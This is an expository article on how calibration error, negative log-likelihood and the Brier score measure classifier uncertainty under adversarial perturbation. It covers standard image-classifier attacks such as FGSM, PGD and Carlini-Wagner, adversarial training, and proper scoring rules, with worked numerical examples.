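# Calibration and negative log-likelihood as measures of classifier uncertainty under adversarial perturbation

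## What are calibration, negative log-likelihood and an adversarial perturbation?

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Neural network classifiers usually output a probability for each class and predict the class with the highest probability. Calibration and negative log-likelihood (NLL) both measure how good those probabilities are. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input that an attacker chooses in order to make the output wrong, whether the predicted class, the probabilities, or both.

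The probabilities matter because people and other programs act on them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where a doctor should take over when the network's confidence in its diagnosis is low. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) discusses credit lending, where a lender sets its prices by the estimated risk of default. In either setting, a correct label with a badly wrong probability can do harm, and accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

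### From logits to scores

The last layer of a classification network produces one real number for each of the K classes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow the usual practice and call these numbers logits. The softmax function turns the logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

For instance, the softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Its outputs are always positive and add up to 1, but we have to measure whether events given a probability of 0.665 actually happen about two-thirds of the time.

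Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but multiplying every logit by a constant changes them (Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*). Doubling the logits above to 4, 2 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The prediction and the order of the classes stay the same, but the top probability rises by about 20 percentage points.

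That top probability is the classifier's confidence, p̂ = max_k p_k. Accuracy is the fraction of inputs on which the predicted class equals the true class, y, and it takes no account of confidence at all. NLL does:

NLL = −(1/n) Σ ln p_y

The sum runs over the n inputs of a test set, and p_y is the probability that the classifier gave to each input's true class. Lower values are better. Guo and colleagues write the sum without dividing by n, but dividing makes results on test sets of different sizes comparable. Deep-learning papers mostly call negative log-likelihood the cross-entropy loss, and classification networks are usually trained to minimise it.

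The Brier score replaces the logarithm with a square. Let t_k be 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Then

Brier score = (1/n) Σ Σ_k (p_k − t_k)²

Papers use different constants in this formula. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) also divides by K, so its figures on a ten-class problem are one tenth of what the formula above gives. Emde and colleagues use a top-label version, (1/n) Σ (c − p̂)², where c is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong.

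The three scores can be compared on a single input with the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, depending on which class turns out to be the true one:

| True class | Probability given to it | −ln p_y | Full Brier score | Top-label Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.665 | 0.408 | 0.180 | 0.112 |
| Second | 0.245 | 1.408 | 1.021 | 0.443 |
| Third | 0.090 | 2.408 | 1.330 | 0.443 |

The last two rows have the same top-label Brier score because that score depends only on the confidence and on whether the prediction was right. The other two scores also depend on the probability given to the true class. For one input, the full Brier score cannot exceed 2 and the top-label version cannot exceed 1, but −ln p_y has no upper limit. It is 6.9 when the true class gets a probability of 0.001 and infinite when that probability is zero. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate an average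 NLL.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that NLL and the full Brier score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. For NLL, this follows from Gibbs' inequality.

All of these scores need the true class, which a system in use does not have. Predictive entropy needs only the probabilities:

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. For the example above it is 0.83, against a maximum of 1.10. Some models average the probabilities from several networks, or from several random draws of one network's weights. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) calls the entropy of this average the total uncertainty. Entropy measures only how spread out the probabilities are, so a network that puts 0.99 on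 the wrong class has a very low entropy.

### Calibration and how to estimate it

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by the condition

P(prediction is right | p̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

Calibration is different from accuracy. On a two-class problem where each class makes up half of the data, a classifier that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the classes apart. A network with 95% accuracy can still be badly calibrated if it assigns a confidence of 0.999 to every prediction.

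We cannot check the condition exactly on a finite test set, because confidence is continuous and hardly any two predictions share the same value. The standard workaround is to sort the predictions by confidence into M bins of width 1/M and compute the accuracy, acc(m), and mean confidence, conf(m), of each bin m. A reliability diagram plots acc(m) against conf(m). Under perfect calibration every bin lies on the diagonal, and a bin below the diagonal holds overconfident predictions. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may involve a few inputs or thousands.

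Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by weighting each gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Suppose a classifier makes twenty predictions. Ten have a confidence of 0.9, and seven of those are right; ten have a confidence of 0.6, and six of those are right. The gap is |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.2 for the first ten and zero for the rest. Each group is half of the total, so

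ECE = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10

The accuracy is 13 out of 20, or 0.65, and the top-label Brier score is 0.245. Calculating the NLL also requires the probability assigned to the true class when the prediction was wrong. If there are only two classes, that probability is 0.1 for a mistake made at 0.9 confidence and 0.4 for a mistake made at 0.6, so the NLL is 0.719. This is slightly worse than the 0.693 from always assigning 0.5 to each class, even though the classifier is more accurate than chance. The three mistakes made at 0.9 account for nearly half of the total NLL.

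Two variants of ECE appear often. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, 0.2 in this example. AdaECE, which Emde and colleagues report, sets the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of predictions. Like ECE, both variants ignore the probabilities of all classes except the top one. All three also depend to some degree on the choice of bins.

The usual repair for a miscalibrated network is temperature scaling, which *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes as arguably the most common calibration method. It divides every logit by a single positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

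p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities towards 1/K, and a temperature below 1 pushes the largest of them towards 1. Dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. Guo and colleagues choose the temperature T that minimises NLL on a held-out validation set. Deep networks are often overconfident, so the fitted T is usually above 1.

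Temperature scaling adjusts every prediction with a single number, so it can't correct each confidence level separately. For the same twenty predictions, again with two classes, the best temperature is about 2.44. It lowers the confidence of 0.9 to 0.71, close to the true rate of 0.7, but it also lowers the confidence of 0.6, which was already correct, to 0.54. ECE falls from 0.10 to about 0.035 and NLL from 0.719 to 0.646. As Guo and colleagues state, the method also assumes that the validation and test data come from the same distribution, which is not true when an attacker has altered the test inputs.

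In selective classification, a model gives no answer when an uncertainty score, such as predictive entropy, passes a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) brought the method to deep learning in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes its two measures, coverage (the share of inputs that get an answer) and selective risk (the error rate among those answers), and explains that lowering selective risk generally lowers coverage too.

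### Perturbations and the attacks that find them

An attack on a classifier needs a limit on how much the attacker can change the input, since otherwise they could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, ε. The attacker may replace the input x with x + δ if the size of δ, in some stated norm, is at most ε and the result is still a valid input. The permitted inputs form a norm ball around x, which Croce and Hein call the threat model.

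Carlini and Wagner describe the three norms in common use. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. On images with values between 0 and 1, an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to about 3 per cent of the full range. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm matches human perception exactly. A claim of robustness holds only for the norm and budget used to test it.

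Within the ball, the attacker looks for the worst point:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets worse for the true class y. The attacker usually wants to change the predicted class, and an attack with this aim is called a label attack. Whether the class has changed is a yes-or-no condition with no slope for an algorithm to follow, so the attack uses a smooth loss instead. Robust accuracy is the fraction of inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack. It is an upper estimate, because a better attack might find errors that this one missed.

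*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such a small change matters. If the model has weights w, the perturbation shifts its output by the dot product of w and δ. The attacker gets the largest shift by setting each entry of δ to ε times the sign of the matching weight. The shift is then ε·m·n, where n is the number of input values and m is the average absolute value of the weights. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01 the output moves by 0.96, which is enough to change many decisions. With ε and m fixed, the shift grows with the size of the image.

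The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, carries this step over to neural networks by treating the loss as if it were linear near x:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The gradient ∇L is taken with respect to the input, and the attack requires one gradient computation. The attack finds the exact worst case in the L∞ ball for logistic regression but only approximates it for a deep network, because the gradient at x may poorly predict the loss at the edge of the ball.

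Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient at each:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

The projection Π returns the point to the ball whenever a step takes it outside. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, the attack increases the loss. The search can get stuck at a local maximum, so Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restart it from many random points inside the ball (*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, 2017).

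The Carlini–Wagner attack turns the problem round. Instead of fixing a budget and maximising the damage, it picks a wrong class t and looks for the smallest change that produces it. The L2 version minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(z_other − z_t, −κ)

where z_other is the largest logit among the classes other than t, and a binary search sets the constant c. The second term shrinks as t overtakes its rivals and goes flat once t leads by κ, so κ controls how confident the wrong answer will be. With κ = 0 the search stops as soon as t draws level. At that point two classes are practically tied, and the confidence can be hardly more than 0.5. PGD has no such stopping point and keeps pushing for as long as the loss rises. The two attacks may thus produce the same wrong label with very different confidence, which is one reason why a calibration figure "under attack" means little until the attack has a name.

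AutoAttack is an ensemble of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled so that nobody has to tune an attack by hand for each new defence. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, one maximising cross-entropy and the other a ratio of differences between logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses only the model's output scores. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. The ratio is useful because it doesn't change when the logits are multiplied by a positive constant. Such scaling doesn't change the network's decisions either, but it can push the softmax probability p_y so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy almost vanishes, which can make the network look robust to a gradient attack.

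Adversarial training uses attacks as a defence. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem over the network's parameters θ:

minimise over θ the average, over the data, of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Each training step runs PGD against the current network, replaces the inputs with their perturbed versions, keeps the true labels, and updates θ to lower the resulting loss. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a milder form that weighted the loss equally between clean and FGSM inputs.

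So far, the loss L could be any function that grows as the output gets worse. Feng and colleagues note that most attacks use the cross-entropy, which for a single input is −ln p_y. FGSM and PGD in their standard form therefore maximise the NLL of each input, and adversarial training minimises the worst NLL that its attack can find. The Carlini–Wagner attack and three of AutoAttack's four parts use other losses. For attacks that do use the cross-entropy, a high NLL on attacked inputs is the attack's objective, whereas changes in ECE, the Brier score and predictive entropy are side effects.

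An attack can raise the NLL without changing the predicted label. If −ln p_y is below ln 2 (0.69), the true class has more than half of the probability, so the prediction is right. If it is above ln K (2.30 for ten classes), the true class has less than an equal share, so the prediction is wrong. Between those values, the prediction can be right or wrong. For example, suppose the first of three classes is the true one, and an attack changes their probabilities from 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The NLL rises from 0.05 to 0.92, but the predicted class does not change.

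## Why is negative log-likelihood reported alongside accuracy, and does the reason hold under attack?

A network's probabilities can get worse while its accuracy stays the same, so researchers who care about the probabilities also report a second score, often negative log-likelihood (NLL). Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used it in 2016 to judge deep ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks. The usual justification is that NLL is strictly proper, meaning that every forecast other than the true probabilities has a worse expected score. The proof assumes that nobody picks the input in response to the forecast, but an attacker does.

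### The true probabilities minimise expected NLL

Suppose that the true probabilities of the K classes for some input are q_1, …, q_K and that a classifier outputs p_1, …, p_K. The label is a random draw from q, so the expected NLL is

E[−ln p_y] = −Σ_k q_k ln p_k = −Σ_k q_k ln q_k + Σ_k q_k ln(q_k / p_k) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The first term is the entropy of the true distribution, which no classifier can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to p, a measure of how far the forecast is from the truth. NLL is strictly proper if this divergence is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. To prove that, use the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Summing over the classes for which q_k is above zero,

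−KL(q‖p) = Σ_k q_k ln(p_k / q_k) ≤ Σ_k q_k (p_k / q_k − 1) = Σ_k p_k − 1 ≤ 0

The final sum may leave out some classes, so it is at most 1. Both inequalities are equalities only if p_k = q_k for every class.

For example, suppose the true probability of the first of two classes is 0.9. A forecast of 0.9 has an expected NLL of 0.325, which is the entropy. The expected NLL is 0.470 for a forecast of 0.99 and 0.551 for a forecast of 0.6, so both overconfidence and underconfidence increase it.

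Accuracy doesn't distinguish these three forecasts, because every forecast above 0.5 in the example has an expected accuracy of 90%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2007) classifies accuracy, as the zero-one score, as proper but not strictly proper. Forecasting the true probabilities achieves the best expected accuracy, but so does any other forecast with the same top class.

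One natural-looking score, the average probability given to the true class, rewards overconfidence. In the example, a forecast of p would score 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 1, so the best strategy is to claim certainty even though the true probability is 0.9. Gneiting and Raftery show that the continuous version of this "linear score" has the same defect.

Much of this theory comes from weather forecasting and from work on eliciting probabilities from experts, where a badly designed score might tempt a person to report probabilities they don't believe. Propriety still matters for neural networks, which have no such incentive. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* (2007) argues that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts consistently, whether or not anyone hopes to influence a forecaster. Under an improper score, incorrect probabilities can score better than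 the correct ones.

### Calibration and refinement

The same identity also splits the score of a whole test set into two parts. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derives the split for every strictly proper score on a finite list of classes. Collect all the inputs that receive the same probability vector p, and let c be the actual class frequencies among them. Within that group the expected NLL is H(c) + KL(c‖p), by the argument above with c in place of q. Averaging over the groups gives

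NLL = E[KL(c‖p)] + E[H(c)]

The first term, the calibration term, is zero when the forecast probabilities match the frequencies. The second, the refinement term, is small when the forecasts sort the inputs into groups that each consist almost entirely of one class. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) interprets the calibration term as the amount by which the best possible post-processing of the probabilities could lower the loss, and the refinement term as the loss that would remain.

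The twenty predictions from the previous section, which have an NLL of 0.719, illustrate this. If the observed frequencies (0.7 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.6 at a confidence of 0.6) are the true ones, whichever of the two classes the model predicts, then the calibration term is half of KL(0.7‖0.9), or 0.077. The refinement term is the average of the entropies at 0.7 and 0.6, or 0.642. Temperature scaling lowered the NLL to 0.646, so it removed nearly all of the calibration term. Replacing the two confidence levels with any other values could not lower the NLL below 0.642.

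*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits the refinement term again. One part is label noise, which remains even when the input is known exactly. The other part, the grouping term, is information in the input that the classifier discards when it reduces the input to a probability vector. In the paper's example, there are two equally likely inputs. Class 1 has a probability of 0.9 at the first and 0.1 at the second, but the classifier outputs 0.5 for both. This forecast is calibrated, and its NLL is 0.693, of which 0.325 is label noise and 0.368 is the grouping term. Recalibration can't remove the 0.368, because the classifier's output is the same for both inputs.

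ECE has no refinement term, so it can't be strictly proper. On balanced classes, a uniform forecast has an ECE of zero, and so do the true probabilities, given enough data.

On a finite test set, the uninformative forecast can even have a lower ECE than a truthful, informative one. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs from two equally common classes, and a truthful forecaster has confidence 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on 250 inputs each. Chance variation in the labels creates a small gap between confidence and accuracy in every bin, so the forecaster's ECE averages about 0.02. A constant forecast of 0.5 puts all 1,000 inputs in one bin, and its ECE averages about 0.013.

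Two models can have the same accuracy and ECE even when one gives more useful confidence scores. For example, suppose a ten-class model is right half of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.5. A second model reports 0.8 on half of the inputs, where it is right 80% of the time, and 0.2 on the other half, where it is right 20% of the time. Both have 50% accuracy and zero ECE. If each spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes, the first has an NLL of 1.79 and the second 1.60. The second model is more useful because a user can accept the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence and send the rest to a person.

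The calibration term in NLL is also stricter than ECE because it compares the whole probability vector with the class frequencies. A model can have zero ECE and still misjudge which other class is most likely.

### Two models with 50% accuracy under attack

Suppose that an attack leaves two ten-class models with a robust accuracy of 50%. Model A has a confidence of 0.99 on every attacked input and gives the true class 0.001 when it is wrong. Model B has a confidence of 0.6 and gives the true class 0.2 when it is wrong. Their scores are

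NLL of A = 0.5 × (−ln 0.99) + 0.5 × (−ln 0.001) = 0.005 + 3.454 = 3.46

NLL of B = 0.5 × (−ln 0.6) + 0.5 × (−ln 0.2) = 0.255 + 0.805 = 1.06

The table adds a uniform guesser, and it assumes that the leftover probability is spread evenly over the remaining classes.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Full Brier score | Top-label Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.49 | 3.46 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
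| B | 50% | 0.10 | 1.06 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Uniform guess | 10% | 0 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Model A has a worse NLL than uniform guessing, although it is right five times as often. The exponential of minus the NLL is the geometric mean of the probability given to the true class, which is 0.35 for B, 0.10 for uniform guessing and 0.03 for A. A is still a better choice than guessing for someone who needs only a label, but anyone who bets according to the stated probabilities would lose far more with A.

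In the last column, the uniform guess has the best top-label Brier score by a wide margin. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) gives a decomposition that explains this surprising result. If a is the model's overall accuracy, the top-label Brier score equals a(1 − a), minus a term for how well the confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, plus a calibration term. The first term is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and only 0.09 at 10%, because it is easy to forecast the correctness of a model that is nearly always wrong. A strong attack can therefore improve this score. The score compares confidence estimates fairly when accuracy is equal, so it is a poor way to compare models whose robust accuracy differs.

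### NLL or the Brier score?

The full Brier score doesn't have that problem, and it is strictly proper too. Its expected value is 1 − Σ q_k² + Σ (p_k − q_k)², so a squared distance takes the place of the KL divergence. Propriety alone gives no reason to choose between the two scores, and Bröcker notes that the ranking of two imperfect forecasts may depend on the score. Let two binary classifiers both be right on 99% of inputs, one with a constant confidence of 0.99999 and the other with a constant 0.93. The first has the worse NLL, 0.115 against 0.098, but the better top-label Brier score, 0.0100 against 0.0135. (With two classes the full Brier score is exactly twice the top-label one, so it gives the same ranking.)

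The disagreement arises because NLL's penalty for confident errors has no limit. Gneiting and Raftery explain what this means for decisions by considering a user who acts whenever the probability of an event exceeds a threshold t, which depends on the relative severity of the two possible mistakes. Every proper score for two classes amounts to a weighted average of the losses over all such thresholds. The Brier score weights them equally, while NLL weights them by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01. NLL therefore suits problems in which one mistake is far worse than the other and the difference between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 matters.

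NLL is also local, meaning it depends only on the probability assigned to the class that occurred. If the true class gets 0.2, the NLL is 1.61 whether the other 0.8 is all on one wrong class or spread evenly over nine, while the full Brier score is 1.28 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. Gneiting and Raftery report an argument by the statistician José Bernardo that only the probability near the true value should count, and call it debatable. The argument seems weak for a classifier under attack, because putting 0.8 on one wrong class produces a wrong prediction and spreading it over nine does not.

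The main argument for the Brier score is its stability. When a network misclassifies an input, its NLL on that input lies between the gap z_max − z_y and that gap plus ln K, where z_max is the largest logit, z_y is the logit of the true class and K is the number of classes. An attack that opens a gap of 50 on only 1% of the inputs adds 0.5 to the average NLL, which can outweigh the contribution of all the other inputs. The same inputs can add at most 0.02 to the full Brier score. Multiplying all logits by ten also multiplies these gaps by ten without changing any predictions, so NLL under attack partly measures the network's logit scale. That scale matters to users who rely on the probabilities, but it is a poor indicator of how many inputs the attack caused the network to misclassify. It is sensible to report both NLL and the Brier score.

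### When the attacker chooses last

In the example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, class 1 has a true probability of 0.9 at input x_1 and 0.1 at input x_2. Suppose the two inputs are close enough that an attacker can replace either with the other, and that the attacker sees the label before choosing. Standard evaluations give the attacker this knowledge, since the loss that PGD maximises contains the true label.

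The truthful forecast has a clean NLL of 0.325. The attacker shows x_2 when the label is class 1 and x_1 when it is the other class. In both cases the forecast gives the label a probability of only 0.1, so the NLL on every input is −ln 0.1 = 2.303.

To find the best forecast against this attacker, let a and b be the probabilities that the classifier gives to class 1 at x_1 and x_2. Each class makes up half of the data, so the attacked NLL is

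−½ ln min(a, b) − ½ ln(1 − max(a, b))

If a and b differ, lowering the larger to equal the smaller reduces the second term and leaves the first unchanged. The optimum therefore has a = b, and the best common value is 0.5, which gives ln 2, or about 0.693.

| Forecast at x_1 and x_2 | Clean NLL | Attacked NLL | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (truthful) | 0.325 | 2.303 | 90% | 0% |
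| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.441 | 1.204 | 90% | 0% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 50% | 50% |

The attack in this game also flips the predicted class, but the conflict remains even when it doesn't. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 instead, class 1 is more likely at both points. The truthful forecast and a constant forecast of 0.75 then both predict class 1 everywhere, and both are right 75% of the time with or without the attack. The truthful forecast has the lower clean NLL, 0.499 against 0.562, but the attack raises its NLL to 0.959 and leaves the constant forecast's unchanged.

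The proof that NLL is proper takes an expectation over labels with the input and the forecast held fixed, so it holds for any fixed distribution of inputs and labels, including one that an attacker has produced. But the "true probabilities" are then those of the attacked data. In the first game, the attack on the truthful forecast produces a data set in which x_2 always has class 1 and x_1 never does. The best forecast for class 1 on that data set is 0 at x_1 and 1 at x_2, which gives an NLL of zero. However, an attacker who can respond to this forecast will stop swapping the points, and the forecast's NLL on clean data is infinite.

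A worst-case score lets the attacker respond to each forecast, so different forecasts face different data and propriety doesn't apply across them. However, an attacker could ignore the label and choose between x_1 and x_2 by coin toss. Each point would then belong to class 1 half the time, and no forecast could achieve an average negative log-likelihood below 0.693. A forecast of 0.5 is therefore truthful for the least favourable distribution the attacker can create, though not for the original one.

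If researchers perturb a test set once, against some other model, and then score several classifiers on it, propriety holds and the classifier with the lowest expected NLL has the best probabilities for that set. If they instead run the attack separately against each classifier, as white-box evaluations do, each classifier is scored on a different test set. Gneiting and Raftery warn meteorologists that when scores come from different places or seasons, a difference in predictability can be mistaken for a difference in skill, and the same warning applies directly to scores from different attacked test sets.

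Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, solve the general version of the two-point game for two classes and any finite data set. They draw a graph with one vertex for each labelled example and join two examples of different classes if an attacker could turn both into the same input. Let r_v be the lowest probability that a classifier gives to the true class of example v anywhere within the attacker's reach, and let w_v be the weight of that example in the data. Two joined examples u and v share a reachable input, and the probabilities at that input add up to 1, so r_u + r_v ≤ 1. The lowest possible attacked NLL is then the solution of

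minimise −Σ_v w_v ln r_v, subject to 0 ≤ r_v ≤ 1 and r_u + r_v ≤ 1 for every joined pair

This problem is convex, and a special-purpose algorithm from the same paper solves it in tens of seconds for standard image benchmarks. Bhagoji and colleagues compared the bound with the loss that adversarial training reached. Training came close to the bound at small perturbation budgets but fell short at larger ones. The shortfall was smaller for cross-entropy than earlier work had found for the error rate.

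They also solve the case of two bell-shaped (Gaussian) classes, which shows how worst-case forecasts relate to truthful ones. The attacker's best strategy moves each class towards the other by a fixed amount, and the best classifier gives the true probabilities for the shifted classes. For equally common classes in one dimension, centred at 1 and −1, with a variance of 1 and a budget of 0.5, the true probability of the upper class at x = 1 is 0.88, but the worst-case optimal classifier gives 0.73. Worst-case training should therefore produce some underconfidence on clean inputs when classes overlap, which is relevant to the underconfidence researchers find in adversarially trained networks.

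The bound also shows that the conflict disappears when no two examples of different classes are within the attacker's reach of a common input. The graph then has no edges, so every r_v can equal 1 and the lowest attacked NLL is zero. Likewise, if the label is certain and stays the same throughout each ball, the truthful forecast gives probability 1 to the right class everywhere and is optimal with or without the attack. Small budgets on clear photographs are probably close to this case. Propriety fails for inputs that are ambiguous or become ambiguous within the budget, which are the inputs where good probabilities are most needed.

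### Changing the definition of robust error

One response is to keep the attacker but change what the forecast has to match. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, locate the problem in the usual robust error. In its expected form, it averages over inputs x the quantity

max over x' in the ball of KL( q(·|x) ‖ p(·|x') )

where q(·|x) stands for the true class probabilities at x and p(·|x') for the model's output at the perturbed input. The formula asks the output everywhere in the ball to equal the truth at the centre. If the true probabilities vary within the ball, the truth itself violates this demand. Pang and colleagues call it a paradox that the true distribution is not an optimally robust model of itself. Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the two at the same point:

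max over x' in the ball of KL( q(·|x') ‖ p(·|x') )

The true probabilities make this zero at every x', so they are optimal again. In the first two-point game, the truthful forecast has a usual robust error of 1.758, and the constant 0.5 has 0.368. Under SCORE, the truthful forecast has an error of zero and the constant one still has 0.368, so the ranking reverses.

The cost is that SCORE requires the true probabilities at the perturbed point, and nobody has those for real images. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate the gradients they needed and found the estimates too noisy. They turned to a bound instead. If an ordinary distance replaces the KL divergence, then

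|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C

where R is the usual robust error and C is the average, over inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the ball. Training can therefore lower R as a stand-in for SCORE, but only down to C. Below that point, pushing R further down forces SCORE up. The two-point game shows this with the distance that adds up the absolute differences. There C is 1.6, and the constant forecast has R = 0.8, so its SCORE must be at least 0.8, which is exactly what it is. Pang and colleagues offer this as one explanation of why adversarial training overfits if it runs for too long, and they say that the explanation is not conclusive.

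The theory led them to train with squared error, the quantity behind the Brier score, instead of the KL divergence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained a ResNet-18 against PGD and tested it with AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255. With a cap on the loss values, the switch raised robust accuracy from 48.39% to 49.63% and clean accuracy from 82.46% to 82.80%. With TRADES, another form of adversarial training, robust accuracy rose from 49.14% to 49.57% and clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.75%. These modest gains in accuracy don't establish that the probabilities moved closer to the truth. The evidence for that comes from a one-dimensional toy problem with known probabilities, where a network trained on SCORE nearly recovered them and a network trained on the usual robust error did not.

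Pang and colleagues keep the test criterion unchanged and assume that the most likely class is the same throughout the ball, so robust accuracy means the same thing under either definition. The assumption is common in this literature and reasonable for small budgets. It holds in the game with 0.9 and 0.6 but not in the one with 0.9 and 0.1. No similar assumption justifies attacked NLL, which remains a worst-case score against the original label.

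### The other meaning of "calibration"

Papers on adversarial robustness also use the word "calibration" for something unrelated to confidence. Error rates are hard to minimise directly, so training minimises a smoother surrogate loss such as cross-entropy. Theorists call a surrogate calibrated if, at each input, minimising the expected surrogate loss also minimises the expected error. Consistency is the corresponding property for the whole data distribution. A search for "adversarial calibration" will return papers on both meanings, but theorems about calibrated surrogates don't apply to ECE.

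The main result on surrogate losses, proved for two classes in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022), is that no convex surrogate is calibrated or consistent for the adversarial error. This error counts an input as wrong if any point in the perturbation ball around it is misclassified. The two-class NLL is one of these convex losses, equal to ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the logit margin m is the true class's logit minus the other's. Minimizing the worst-case NLL is therefore not guaranteed, in general, to give the best possible robust accuracy.

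When an input is equally likely to belong to either class, a convex loss is smallest on average at a margin of zero, which for NLL means a forecast of 0.5. That forecast is the correct probability, but it puts the input on the decision boundary, where a tiny perturbation can flip the predicted label in either direction. The attacker can therefore make the classifier wrong whichever class occurs. A classifier that predicted the same class throughout the perturbation ball would be wrong only half the time. Meunier and colleagues show that certain non-convex losses, which they call shifted odd losses, avoid this problem because a margin of zero doesn't minimise them.

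Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) had reached a similar conclusion for linear classifiers in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*. In their two-dimensional illustration, 10.4% of the points lay within the perturbation radius of the boundary after training with a convex hinge loss, compared with 1.2% after training with a non-convex ramp loss. They later rewrote the paper because it had used the wrong definition of calibration and had wrongly claimed that calibration always implies consistency. The negative result still holds in the rewritten version, with an exception. Convex losses can be calibrated for linear classifiers under Massart's noise condition, which keeps the true class probabilities a fixed distance away from one half.

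## What happens to calibration and likelihood when an attack changes the label?

A label attack turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, and it usually changes the confidence too. Emde and colleagues note that people often overlook this effect on confidence, although calibration depends on both correctness and confidence. The final confidence depends largely on when the attack stops.

### From the right class to a wrong one

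Suppose a classifier gives an input logits of 4, 1 and 0 for three classes, the first of which is the true one. The true class has a probability of 0.936, so the NLL is 0.07. An attack then changes the logits to 1.5, 4.5 and 0, which lowers the true class's probability to 0.047 and raises the NLL to 3.06. The classifier now predicts the second class with a probability of 0.94, so it is about as confident as before, but wrong.

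Real attacks don't move the logits in a straight line, but a straight line is enough to show what happens along the way. The last row below extends the line by half its length.

| Position | Logits | Probability of true class | Confidence | NLL | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 4, 1, 0 | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Halfway | 2.75, 2.75, 0 | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
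| Attacked input | 1.5, 4.5, 0 | 0.047 | 0.943 | 3.06 | 0.25 |
| Half as far again | 0.25, 6.25, 0 | 0.002 | 0.996 | 6.00 | 0.03 |

NLL rises throughout the attack. Confidence falls until the two leading classes tie and then rises again, while entropy rises and then falls. The attacked input ends with slightly lower entropy than the clean one, so a user who can't see the true label would judge it the safer of the two.

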